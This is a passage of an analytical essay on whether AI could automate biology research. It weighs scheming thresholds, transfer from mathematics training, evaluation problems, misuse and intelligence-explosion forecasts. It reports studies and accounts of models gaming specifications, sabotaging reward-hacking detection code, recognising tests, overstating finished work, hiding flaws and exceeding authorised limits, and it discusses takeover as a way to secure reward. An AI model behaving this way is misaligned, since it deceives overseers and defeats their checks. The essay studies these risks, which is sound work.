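Greenblatt gives three reasons why risk rises with capability. First, more capable systems are likely to do more reasoning that people can't read and to get more of their skill from reinforcement learning on long tasks, and he expects both to make hidden misalignment more likely. Second, people use capable systems more and give them more freedom to act. Third, a more capable system that seeks power is better at getting it. Freedom to act would differ little between the two routes, since a laboratory would probably give an AI biologist the same equipment however its developers trained it. The other two reasons imply that the route needing the weaker system is less risky.

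Carlsmith is less sure that a system good enough for research would scheme. To scheme, a system has to understand its own situation, make plans and have long-term goals. A research field may have a long-term aim, but each AI system working in it could have a limited task with a short-term goal. He thought it quite unlikely that the models of 2025 were scheming. If the first systems able to automate research came soon, he expected them to resemble those models, and so perhaps not to scheme either.

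To measure S, researchers would have to train similar systems to different levels of capability and find the level at which scheming begins. A system that was good at scheming would hide it, so most of the available evidence is about milder misbehaviour.

### Bad habits that transfer

Some of this evidence comes from the kind of training that the transfer route relies on. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight tasks in which a model could score well by doing something its users wouldn't want. In one, the model had to complete a set of subtasks, such as summarising an article, but one of the files was empty. The model had information showing that an automatic check looked only at whether every subtask had an answer in the right format. If the model made up a summary of the missing article without mentioning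 the problem, the team counted that as gaming the task.

They compared four pairs of open models. In each pair, the second model was the first one trained further with reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems with verifiers, and sometimes on other tasks. In every pair, the further-trained model gamed the tasks more often, with increases of 32% to 170%. On average, the rate rose by 301% on the three tasks that involved code and by 43% on the five that didn't. So some of the tendency to game tasks seems to have carried over to new kinds of task along with the skills.

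Part of the increase may reflect greater ability, because the original models sometimes couldn't get far enough in a complicated task to cheat. The developer's choices also seem to matter. Among the leading models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested, xAI's Grok 4 gamed the tasks most often and two Claude models least often. Telling a model not to exploit a particular flaw, or letting it give up on an impossible task, reduced the gaming but didn't eliminate it.

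In a study Anthropic published in November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues showed that reward hacking can lead to worse behaviour. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where the cheats worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to that training. When the team asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code about 12% of the time.

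The team had made cheating unusually likely by telling the model how to do it. When they also told the model during training that cheating was acceptable there, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. So a flawed verifier can cause serious trouble in a system of ordinary strength, and developers can prevent some of the harm without making the system weaker. Developers taking the evaluation route would also use verifiers, and theirs would probably have more flaws.

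### Models that notice tests

Developers who rely on transfer have to test whether a model behaves well in fields where they can't grade its work. Such tests are less informative if the model recognises them. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for scheming, found that the rate at which a model's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated rose from 2% to 20.6% over one OpenAI training run.

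A scheming system would need to recognize tests in order to behave well only while people were watching, though a system can recognize a test without scheming. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six open models and found that all of them internally represent the difference between a test and real use. Counting a model's remarks about being tested may therefore underestimate how often it can tell. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to assess the alignment of a leading model because its outputs referred to being tested so often that the results would be unreliable.

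*SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, gives some idea of the effect on scores. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash suspected a test, 24% of its attempts at hazardous tasks were unsafe, compared with 39% when it didn't. If those rates applied to the model that OpenAI and Apollo studied, the rise in its awareness from 2% to 20.6% would lower its measured rate of unsafe behaviour from 38.7% to 35.9%, even without any improvement in real use. That error is small, but it would grow to 15 points if the model recognised every test. The difference between DeepSeek's two rates may have another cause, since the most obviously dangerous tasks may both look like tests and prompt more caution. *SayDo* found no systematic influence of awareness on outcomes overall.

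In September 2026, Reuters reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. This fits the worry that stronger systems are harder to control, but a model can overstep its limits by pursuing its task too eagerly, without any plan to deceive its developers or gain power. OpenAI also noticed the problem, whereas a model skilled at deception might have hidden it.

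### Careless work where checking is hard

Current models have a more ordinary fault that may matter just as much for biology. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), Greenblatt reports that, in his experience with long, difficult tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often overstated what they had done, played down problems and stopped early while claiming to have finished. They did this most when a program couldn't easily check the work.

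In one case, he had models build a set of questions that should have taken several steps to answer, but the questions already contained the answer to one of the steps. When he asked for examples, the model presented them neatly and mentioned no problem. When he asked whether anything was wrong, it immediately pointed out the flaw. In another, he asked a model to combine several approaches to a task with a numerical score, one of which had got its score by cheating. The model had identified the cheating but didn't report it clearly, and he lost time on the result.

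Greenblatt doesn't think these models were scheming. He suspects that training rewarded the appearance of success on hard-to-grade tasks, which left them with a loose collection of bad habits. He also warns that his evidence is mostly personal experience, and that he uses the models in unusually demanding ways.

Matthew Schwartz, a physics professor at Harvard, had similar trouble when he wrote a theoretical paper with Claude. In an account quoted in the LessWrong discussion of *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, he says Claude adjusted parameters to make plots agree instead of looking for the real errors. It also dropped part of an uncertainty estimate that seemed too large and smoothed the curve to make it look better. Schwartz could catch this because he knew the subject well enough to check every step. A biologist might need months in the laboratory to find the same kind of mistake.

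In a note to the post, Greenblatt argues that the danger from scheming depends mostly on a system's underlying capability, and much less on how hard developers have trained it to do good work. If a system does careless work in biology, its users need a more capable one to get the same amount of useful research, and they take on the added risk. Carelessness therefore raises the threshold T but leaves S roughly unchanged. This is one way Carlsmith's warning could come true even if mathematics teaches a system most of what a biologist needs to know.

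Developers may be able to fix the carelessness. Greenblatt gives a 70% chance that the behaviour he describes will become much rarer within a year, on tasks that are as hard for future models as his tasks were for the models he used. But he thinks similar problems will very likely persist on the work that is hardest to check, where even experts disagree. One commenter replied that Anthropic was already claiming improvements in its next model, Opus 4.7.

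The longest reply, in an earlier copy of the same discussion, came from an employee of an AI company, who accepted much of the description but argued that these faults are less frightening than the ones people had feared. In the employee's view, current models don't seek power across many situations or strategically undermine their training and oversight, and they generally admit mistakes when asked. The employee concluded that scheming will probably first appear in more capable systems than people used to expect (a higher S), which makes it more likely that AI can do expert-level alignment research before then.

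Greenblatt agreed that current models probably aren't scheming but drew a weaker conclusion. He recalled that in 2024 he would have put the chance of scheming at this level of capability at about 2%, so not seeing it hardly changed his mind. Someone who had put it at 30% should change their mind much more. He also thinks the risk would rise considerably if developers moved to systems that do long chains of internal reasoning that nobody can read.

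Ryan Greenblatt says that basic methods for using AI to help people oversee stronger AI have worked better than he expected, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. If these methods keep working, a company could use a somewhat stronger system at the same level of risk.

### Flawed graders can teach deception too

The evaluation route requires developers to train models on work that is hard to judge. Greenblatt suspects this training is partly why models overstate their results. He thinks it probably improves their work overall while also encouraging them to deceive the grader.

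Suppose a model has failed to find the cause of a disease. If it admits this, it gets a reward of 0. If it bluffs, the grader catches it with probability c and gives it −k, and otherwise gives it 1. The expected reward for bluffing is

(1 − c) − c × k,

which is positive whenever c is less than 1/(1 + k). If the penalty is as large as the reward (k = 1), training encourages bluffing unless the grader catches at least half the bluffs. Tests might manage that for a simple program. A grader who caught only one bluff in ten about a new disease gene would need a penalty more than nine times the reward. Such a large penalty would also punish honest answers severely whenever the grader mistook one for a bluff.

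So a partly successful evaluation route could produce a worse-behaved system than training on mathematics alone. Graders who consistently prefer a confident answer to an honest one would teach the system to bluff. The random verifier errors that training tolerated in the programming experiment wouldn't have this effect, because they don't favour bluffing over honesty.

Developers could avoid some of this by waiting for real results. According to one reply to Greenblatt's post, much of what is hard to check now becomes easier to check later. Laboratory results do eventually expose many wrong predictions. But a system that learns from rewards that arrive months later may learn to plan months ahead. Greenblatt warns that training on long, real-world tasks could teach a system to pursue apparent success over longer periods, including by tampering with the evidence people will use to judge it.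 In the worst case, the system's most reliable way to secure its reward would be to take over.

Mathematics problems, by contrast, usually take no more than one sitting. A system trained on them could become very strong without developing a tendency to pursue long-term outcomes. It would probably need some experience of long projects to do biology well, though. Developers could provide that with long programming tasks, but those might also teach it that undesirable tendency.

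S may therefore depend on the route. A system trained on mathematics with reliable checks could become quite powerful before scheming was a serious risk, while training on biology with weak graders could bring the risk on earlier. If S differs between the routes, the order E, S, T is no longer enough to show that evaluation is safer. Developers would have to show that E is below the level at which their own method starts to produce schemers.

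### Misuse

A system that reaches E before it can scheme could still be dangerous, because its expert knowledge of biology could help a person who wants to cause harm. Training directly on biology develops that knowledge.

Anthropic and OpenAI both take this risk seriously. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in its system card (published safety report) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model hadn't crossed its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in biology. OpenAI uses that rating for models that could give people with basic training meaningful help with a known biological threat, and it applies the safeguards for that level as a precaution.

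These ratings are companies' judgements about what the models they sell might do. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found no significant benefit for beginners, but it provides little evidence about trained people with money and equipment, the group that concerns Anthropic.

GPT-5.3-Codex is mainly a programming model, so a company can face this problem without building an AI biologist. A system that became a good biologist through transfer would also know how to do harm. Direct training would create that knowledge in a weaker and perhaps cheaper system, which more companies could build or copy. But a company can limit a specialised system to approved laboratories, whereas millions of people may use a general system that has learned biology through transfer.

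So a lower E reduces the danger from scheming but may bring forward the danger from misuse. Developers can manage misuse partly by controlling who has access, but that doesn't help against a system whose own aims are dangerous.

### Would any good AI biologist be dangerous?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to argue that advanced AI could kill everyone, thinks a very smart system that understands biology is unsafe whichever route its developers took. If he is right, S is below both E and T, and better evaluation of biology wouldn't make an AI biologist safe.

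Barnett and Gillen (2024) set out a similar position in detail in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes of Training Powerful AI*. They consider AI systems that could dramatically speed up scientific projects on the scale of the Manhattan Project or curing cancer. Such a project succeeds only if it achieves its intended outcome, which requires overcoming many kinds of obstacle that nobody has met before. They argue that a system able to do this will be well described as choosing its actions to achieve goals. They expect those goals to be unintended and catastrophic if developers build the system with current methods.

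This argument applies whether training uses mathematics or rubrics, because both routes aim to produce the ability that makes the system dangerous: getting a difficult result in the world despite new obstacles. The only exceptions are projects that can do without such a system.

Carlsmith discusses a related view, which he calls "If science then scheming", that any AI doing serious science at the level of top humans would scheme by default. He describes two arguments for it. One is that such a system would have to be a planner that understands its situation and has long-term goals, and that systems like that scheme by default. The other is that a system this capable would start to reflect on what it really wants and find that its values differ from people's. He doesn't try to settle the matter, but he notes that these arguments imply strong predictions about how little science people could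 do with systems that don't scheme.

Those predictions haven't yet had a good test. Nobody has reported scheming in Claude's protein design work or GPT-5's work on cell-free synthesis, both of which are real contributions to science. But people chose the goals and limited what the systems could do, and neither project was comparable to curing cancer. Someone who believes "if science then scheming" can still argue that scheming begins at a higher level of scientific ability.

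The disagreement is about whether people can divide a large project into parts that are safe to delegate to AI. If biologists choose the goal and AI systems do a long series of limited tasks, no system needs to pursue the final outcome. That would suit Carlsmith's suggestion that research systems could have near-term goals. But people would still have to decide which tasks matter and how the results fit together. LabBench suggests that models are weakest at these decisions, so at present people would have to make them anyway. If models improve, companies will be tempted to delegate those decisions too.

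### Narrow models and "Scientist AI"

Developers could also avoid building a general AI biologist. Biologists could instead use many narrow models, for proteins, DNA and cell images, and do the planning themselves. For example, a model that predicts protein structures takes a sequence and returns a shape. It has no understanding of its developers that it could use to deceive them, and it can't make long-term plans, so it can be better than any person at its task without reaching anything like S.

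This approach needs good evaluation, but only for one task at a time. It works best where biologists have many reliable measurements, as they do for protein structures, and much less well where they disagree about what to measure, as in predicting cell responses. It also leaves out most of what automating biology means here, such as choosing a disease to study or noticing that an experiment has gone wrong. Narrow models can also be misused. A tool that designs useful proteins might help someone design a harmful one, even though the tool has no goals of its own.

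Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2025) propose a broader alternative, a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to account for data, and another would use those theories to answer questions and give a probability for each answer. The system would be general, like those on the transfer route, but its developers would try to keep it from having goals of its own.

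Such a system could still help biologists choose experiments. Take the LabBench problem about whether the NF-κB pathway helps to kill the cells or is only a bystander. Suppose the two explanations are equally likely and a biologist proposes two experiments. The system estimates that the first would point to the right explanation 90% of the time and the second 60% of the time, whichever explanation is true. The expected information from an experiment that is wrong with probability q, measured in bits, is

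1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q).

This gives 0.53 bits for the first experiment and 0.03 for the second, so the biologist should run the first. The system only estimated the probabilities, and a person chose the formula that ranked the experiments. Biologists could also check the estimates against later results. About nine in ten of the predictions that the system gave a 90% chance should come true.

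That check is itself a slow evaluation of biology, so this proposal still depends on evaluation. But in training, developers would reward the system for predicting results accurately rather than for persuading a grader that its research was good. Overconfident forecasts would score badly once the results came in, while a reader might never notice overconfidence in an essay.

Nobody has shown that such a system could match the best general models, which companies train to act because customers want work done. Its developers would also have to make sure it didn't acquire goals by accident, for example by learning to give answers that would cause events to match its predictions. Even if it only answered questions, it could easily become part of an agent. If a laboratory let robots run whichever experiment had the highest score and fed the results back automatically, the combined system would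 act as an agent, although its goal would be a formula that people had written and could read.

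## Would biology be automated before, during or after an intelligence explosion?

Besides the danger from stronger systems, Carlsmith worried that biology might be automated too late. An intelligence explosion might last only a year or so. If companies spent that year automating AI research, they would learn little from biology in time about how to judge research that can't be scored quickly. Other writers disagree with him about the order in which AI will automate different fields, and about whether a system that is excellent at AI research could become good at biology without long practice.

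### Automating AI research first

Carlsmith thinks it might make most sense for companies to focus on AI research during an intelligence explosion. That research could make later systems better at everything, including biology, so a company could put off biology until most of the explosion was over.

Daniel Paleka predicts a similar order but a quicker ending in *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025). ("Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it.) In his view, every serious AI company is trying to automate AI research, and works on other jobs mainly to earn or raise money. Because so much effort goes into AI research, he doubts that many easy gains remain there and expects steady progress. He thinks companies have left easy gains untouched in other fields, so automation can come quickly once companies turn to those fields.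 He expects that for a year or two public models will do jobs such as teaching or writing novels much worse than they could, and that teachers and novelists will then find the change more abrupt than AI researchers do.

Paleka and Carlsmith therefore agree that AI research would be automated before biology. A gap of a year or two might still be too long for Carlsmith, who cares about what companies learn before the intelligence explosion ends.

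A quick catch-up requires models that already have most of the ability, so that developers only need to bring it out. There is some sign of this in biology, where one sentence of advice raised GPT-6 Astra's score on a LabBench task from 4 to 15 out of 20 criteria. But between 2019 and 2023, Paleka writes, models improved at almost everything because companies trained them on more of the internet, and since then companies have improved them with carefully chosen data and practice tasks. Paleka himself thinks another period of broad improvement is less likely, because the abilities that models still lack are specialised and have little to do with each other. If so, biology will need its own practice tasks, and developers can catch up only as fast as they can build them.

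AI research isn't entirely measurable either. Paleka points out that it may take a long time to learn whether a research idea was good. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt* episode (2026), Greenblatt says the hardest decisions to check are those about very large experiments, because a company gets only a few tries at them. But companies can practise at a small scale by asking a model to train a tiny model and having a program score the result. Biologists have no equally good small-scale substitute for a patient. Greenblatt adds that AI researchers can often see when they are halfway to a goal, which is rare in mathematics, and that separate improvements usually add up.

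Models also seem to be better at making research choices in AI than in biology. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites a comparison from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, in which Claude Mythos Preview made better AI research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. On LabBench, no agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first. The two tests are too different to compare directly, but the results fit the order that Carlsmith and Paleka expect.

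### Reed's argument that practice has to come from the world

Tom Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, doubts that the other fields would follow quickly at all. He doesn't think that a datacentre full of brilliant AI researchers, cut off from the rest of the economy, would work out how to cure Alzheimer's disease. His argument has five steps:

1. AI systems become good at what they practise. Their abilities are very uneven, which Reed takes as a sign that they reflect the training data and not a single growing intelligence. He cites the company Mechanize, which builds practice tasks for AI models. By its own account, one engineer spends a week making a task to fix one observed failure.
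2. AI companies lack the material for practising most work. The internet contains an enormous amount of code, which is the work itself. For most other jobs it contains only descriptions and advice. Reed compares training on this to teaching a chess program from commentary instead of games.
3. Learning more from each example doesn't solve the problem, because for many tasks there are no examples to learn from.
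4. Simulation doesn't solve it either. AI researchers can't tell whether success in a simulation is real if they have never seen the real task. In much of the economy, success also depends on what other people want, which nobody knows until those people choose.
5. So the practice has to come from deployment, meaning that companies put AI systems to work in the world and train them on what happens.

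The essay's title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed predicts that an isolated system that used tests to improve itself would appear to approach superintelligence while mostly learning to pass them.

His point about missing records applies well to biology, since papers leave out most of the choices and failures behind their results, but his point about other people's wishes applies poorly, because a cell's behavior doesn't depend on what anyone wants. A good simulation of a cell is possible in principle. Developers lack one because they don't know enough about cells, and laboratories can provide that knowledge without wide deployment of AI in the economy.

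Reed accepts in a footnote that an AI company could recreate parts of the economy for itself, though he expects this to be slow and expensive. For biology, it would mean building laboratories or renting time in them, as OpenAI did with Ginkgo. That is a much smaller task than learning to run every kind of business. So even if Reed is right in general, he gives a reason to expect that automating biology would have to wait for laboratory results, but not for AI to spread through the whole economy.

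The need to build practice tasks one at a time may also cause less delay than he suggests. If biology needed 5,000 tasks and each took one person a week to build, a hundred people could finish in about a year. Greenblatt says AI systems already do much of the work of building them, and that the tasks have improved since 2024 mainly because developers know better what to build. None of this helps where nobody can score the finished task, which is the case in much of biology.

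### Systems that learn on the job

A system might not need to know much biology beforehand if it could learn extremely fast once it started work. Reed considers this objection and replies that developers couldn't find the best way of learning without a wide range of real problems to test it on, which he says evolution had.

Greenblatt thinks developers can make enough varied problems themselves. They could build a huge number of practice tasks in which a system starts out ignorant, has limited resources and must learn from its mistakes to succeed. A system that became very good at these tasks could then join TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, and learn to be an engineer there without having trained in a chip factory. Greenblatt sees an early form of this in programming. He estimates that a current model can learn as much about a large body of code in an hour as a person learns in a few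 weeks, though not as much as someone who has worked on it for two years. Models from a year or two earlier might have learned as much as a person does in a day.

Patel replied that very intelligent people are often ineffective in fields they don't know. He said a bright new graduate put in charge of negotiating with Iran wouldn't know what to do. Greenblatt answered that a good generalist with time to practise and talk to people would do a pretty good job, because most fields are fairly shallow.

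Patel also asked how an AI system doing AI research would know whether its successor had improved at work such as running a business. A quick test can't reproduce a year of running a business. Greenblatt suggested trying the new system on unfamiliar real work for a few days and treating success as evidence of how it would do on longer work.

Greenblatt's plan answers part of Reed's objection. Developers can keep whole types of problem out of training and see how quickly a system learns them, which gives them some evidence for choosing between learning methods. But the problems they make are likely to give quick and clear feedback, because such problems are the easiest to make. A system could become excellent at learning from such feedback and still be poor at learning from a noisy result that arrives a month later. The code example is also easier than biology, because a model can read the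 whole program, while much of what it would need to know about a disease isn't written down anywhere.

Even an AI that learns very efficiently can learn only from the results it gets. It might need only ten rounds of experiments to understand an unfamiliar type of cell, while today's systems might need a thousand, but if each round took four weeks, the ten rounds would still take 40 weeks.

Greenblatt's last argument is that AI could transform the world without being good at everything. He thinks it would be enough for AI systems to excel at designing chips, factories and robots, and at developing AI for new fields with whatever data exist. They could then build many more computers and factories, which would let biology laboratories run far more experiments at once but wouldn't make cells grow faster.

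### Automated thinking and biological results

AI systems could therefore take over a biologist's thinking well before that thinking produces many results. Suppose a project needs 20 experiments that take four weeks each, and researchers need each result before they can choose the next experiment. The experiments take 80 weeks even if the AI system interprets every result instantly. In that time, a capability that doubles every four months would grow to about 24 times its original size, so the project would end with a far more capable AI system than it started with.

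If the explosion lasted a year, the laboratory would finish 13 of the 20 experiments before it ended. In that case, AI would automate the thinking in biology before or during the explosion, but the results of the other seven experiments would come afterwards.

A laboratory can save time by running possible follow-up experiments before it knows which one it needs. Suppose each experiment has two possible results, and each result would lead to a different next experiment. The laboratory could run the first experiment alongside both candidates for the second, then ignore the one it didn't need. This takes three experiments but completes two steps in one four-week round. Completing k steps in one round takes 2ᵏ − 1 experiments.

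| Steps completed per round | Experiments per round | Rounds | Total experiments | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20 | 20 | 80 weeks |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | 30 | 40 weeks |
| 5 | 31 | 4 | 124 | 16 weeks |
| 10 | 1,023 | 2 | 2,046 | 8 weeks |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 1 | 1,048,575 | 4 weeks |

A laboratory can work five times faster by running about six times as many experiments, but each further gain in speed requires many more. Some steps can't start early however many experiments the laboratory runs. For example, if one experiment produces the mice that the next one needs, the next one has to wait.

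Better thinking can reduce the cost. Suppose the AI system predicts each result correctly 90% of the time, and the laboratory runs four experiments at once along the path that the system considers most likely. The first is always useful, the second is useful if the first prediction was right, and so on. An average round completes

1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ ≈ 3.4 steps,

so the project takes about six rounds, or 24 weeks, and needs only 24 experiments. If the system's predictions were no better than coin tosses, an average round would complete 1.9 steps and the project would take about 44 weeks. An AI system that understood biology could therefore speed up the results considerably, but would still have to wait for them.

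The length of a round varies greatly within biology. The cell-free mixtures in the Ginkgo experiment needed about 20 hours, so 20 rounds with no delays in between would take 17 days. CAST, the trial of heart drugs, took 22 months to make one comparison. AI might therefore improve laboratory chemicals long before an intelligence explosion, while its first results on ageing might not arrive until long afterwards.

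This difference also affects which work a company could sensibly postpone. Suppose some purely computational work in biology would take today's AI systems 12 months, and their speed doubles every four months. If the company waits four months and then starts with the faster system, the work takes six months and finishes in month 10, two months earlier than if it had started immediately. Waiting doesn't shorten an experiment in the same way. A company that wanted biological results soon after an intelligence explosion would have to start the slow experiments beforehand, when its systems weren't yet very good at choosing them.

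For Carlsmith's purpose, developers don't need all these new results. They could learn something about judging biological research from completed experiments, as long as the AI system hadn't seen the outcomes. But to learn whether their methods work on open questions, they would have to wait for new experiments.

### Are AI companies neglecting biology?

AI companies were working on biology in 2026. BioCentury's *Mapping AI giants’ bets across the biopharma tech stack* (2026) lists five technology companies that released life sciences products between April and June: Anthropic, NVIDIA, Google, OpenAI and Amazon. Anthropic released Claude Science in June. Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience also helped Anthropic with its protein designs. OpenAI had also trained a specialised model, GPT-Rosalind, and worked with Ginkgo.

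In August, Anthropic also applied Claude to chemistry. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026) reports that Claude completed chemical analyses within minutes. In one, according to the Japanese technology site TechFeed, Claude Opus 5 received a compound's raw measurements and a two-sentence prompt, and took 19 minutes to estimate the compound's purity at 96.4%. An outside laboratory had found 96.33%. General models are also improving at scientific work. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% in September on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of computer-based research tasks, up from 24.7% for its predecessor, Fable 5, according to Anthropic figures reported by R&D World.

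These efforts count against a strong version of the neglect claim, that AI companies will ignore biology until they have automated AI research. They are weaker evidence against Carlsmith's version, because he was describing what companies might do during an explosion. A company can release a life-science product and still devote nearly all its best people and computers to AI research. Products for drug companies also fit Paleka's account, in which AI companies work on other fields to earn money.

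AI companies seem to have automated much more of their own research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced regular figures on this in September 2026. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude either led or collaborated closely with people in more than 90% of the work, but it didn't work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured. Outsiders can't easily check these figures because Anthropic based them on internal records, such as Slack messages.

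By the same definition, Claude arguably led the computational part of both the search that found ART and the protein design work. But those were selected projects, and there is no comparable percentage for biology as a whole. Figures on computing power would be a better test of whether biology is being neglected. Anthropic reported that in one week in July, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development went to safety work. If companies published a similar figure for biology every few months, outsiders could see whether biology's share fell as AI took over more of the AI research.

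On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel mentioned a news report that Google was paying nearly $2 billion for Mechanize. The price suggests that practice tasks are worth a lot to an AI company, but it doesn't show how much Google would pay for tasks in biology.

Biology could also fall behind because of access restrictions, not only neglect. TechFeed reports that Anthropic was restricting the use of its most capable models for life sciences research, and that an access programme for researchers would follow soon. Such restrictions can make misuse harder, but they also leave many biologists with weaker models than AI researchers have.

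But biology doesn't depend on AI companies alone. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that most AI models for science come from universities and government institutions, while industry dominates general-purpose AI. Those institutions would probably keep working on biology whatever the leading companies did, though they would have less computing power and might not have access to the strongest general systems.

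### How strong is the feedback in AI research?

All of this matters less if no explosion is coming. Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep speeding up even if companies added no more people or computer chips, which they call *self-sustaining acceleration*. Better algorithms make AI systems more capable, more capable systems do more research, and that research produces better algorithms. In their model, progress accelerates by itself if

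return to research × extra research from more capable AI × extra capability from better algorithms > 1.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, and estimate the three parts as follows.

- The return to research compares how fast algorithms improve with how fast research effort grows. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the value is about 1.
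- The extra capability from better algorithms is about 6.5. This means that doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points to the index.
- The extra research from more capable AI is the least certain part. For the product to exceed 1, it must be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15. In other words, each additional point on the index has to increase research effort by about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues test this by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. There was no clear productivity benefit at the start of this period, and Anthropic's engineers later said Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% a point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). The product of the three parts is then about 0.56, a little over half of what self-sustaining acceleration needs. Cunningham and colleagues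 think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

This conclusion is fragile. The 9% is an average, and newer models probably add more per point than older ones. If the rise from twofold to fourfold productivity came in the last four points, the recent gain would be about 19% a point, which is above the threshold. The threshold could be wrong too. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate in which algorithms improve tenfold each year. If research effort still only tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. But research effort may now be growing faster, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI said the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding grew a hundredfold in six months.

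In a METR note (2026), two of the researchers who wrote the paper call the calibration very loose and say they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

Anthropic's overall estimate of the speedup is lower than its engineers' estimates. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said in its August risk report that AI has made its research significantly faster, but that it doesn't yet believe the work is moving twice as fast. If research effort had only doubled over those 16 points, the gain would be about 4% a point. Both estimates can be true, because an engineer who writes code four times faster still has to wait for computers to finish the experiments.

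METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which examined Anthropic's February risk report, questions how reliable staff surveys are. It also criticises the report for overlooking the possibility that AI research could accelerate substantially before AI fully automates it. An intelligence explosion might therefore begin while Claude still leads only part of that research.

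Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* takes the opposite view and expects progress to be closer to linear than explosive. It argues that as companies put more computers and agents on a problem, the agents repeat each other's work and more of the effort is lost.

An explosion in AI research also might not speed up the automation of biology. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which matter for the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into better algorithms. For broad capabilities to accelerate too, better algorithms must keep making AI better at other work. Suppose the feedback in AI research has a strength of 1.2, above the threshold of 1 for self-sustaining acceleration. If each 1% improvement in algorithms also weakens their effect on broad capabilities by 0.3%, the total for broad capabilities is 1.2 − 0.3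 = 0.9, which is too low for them to accelerate in this way.

This is close to a mathematical version of Reed's prediction. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near future than a broad one. They can imagine breakthroughs in mathematics and computational chemistry alongside slow progress in messier fields. By that account, the more computational parts of biology would speed up while research that depends on cells and patients lagged. But they add that the acceleration could broaden if a narrow system discovered how to learn efficiently from very little data. That discovery would produce the fast learner that Greenblatt describes and Reed doubts.

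### Forecasts with dates

Most forecasts that give dates are about AI research or work in general. Greenblatt expects AI to fully automate AI research around 2030 or 2031, and to beat people at every job around 2033. If AI research were fully automated, he would expect AI to beat people at the remaining jobs within about a year, because he thinks the automated researchers could make four or five years' worth of ordinary AI progress in that time. Those jobs include the thinking that biologists do, so his forecast implies that AI could do it by about 2033, during an intelligence explosion or soon after.

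Cunningham and colleagues cite Jack Clark of Anthropic, who in May 2026 gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor will exist by the end of 2028. They also cite more cautious forecasts from an August 2025 survey about *effective compute*, which combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. Experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and people with strong forecasting records gave 8%. Much of the evidence that AI speeds up AI research is newer than that survey.

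The best-known forecast for biology is Amodei's from 2024. As Reed summarises it, AI would let people make 50 to 100 years of biological progress in a decade, which means working five to ten times as fast. In the example of 20 experiments, a laboratory would have to finish in 8 to 16 weeks instead of 80. It could finish in 16 weeks by running 124 experiments, or in 8 weeks by running 2,046, if none has to wait for materials from an earlier one. The forecast is therefore easier to believe for experiments on cells than for long clinical trials, where even one round can take years.

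Amodei has since written about nearer events. In August 2026 he wrote on X that Anthropic's biology work was months away from its first "early glimmers" (Mink, 2026, *Claude adds protein design to its resume*). The protein results followed within days, and ART was announced in September. Both are early steps, and neither shows that biology as a whole is now moving five times faster.

In September he also called for companies to coordinate on the pace of frontier AI development. Anthropic says it would expect its measurements of AI-led research to shift if they did. Slower AI research would give biology experiments more time to produce results before AI systems became much stronger. If capabilities doubled once a year instead of every four months, they would grow about threefold during the 80 weeks of experiments, rather than 24-fold.

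## Would success in biology show that AI alignment research can be automated too?

Carlsmith wrote about biology because he wanted to know whether AI systems could take over alignment research. If AI research speeds up sharply while alignment research still depends on people, he expects people to run out of time. He therefore hopes for AI systems that can safely do all the thinking in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. Evaluation is one obstacle, because experts disagree about which existing alignment research is good. If AI systems became good at biology despite its evaluation problem, people might reasonably expect them to become good at alignment research too.

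### The argument for comfort

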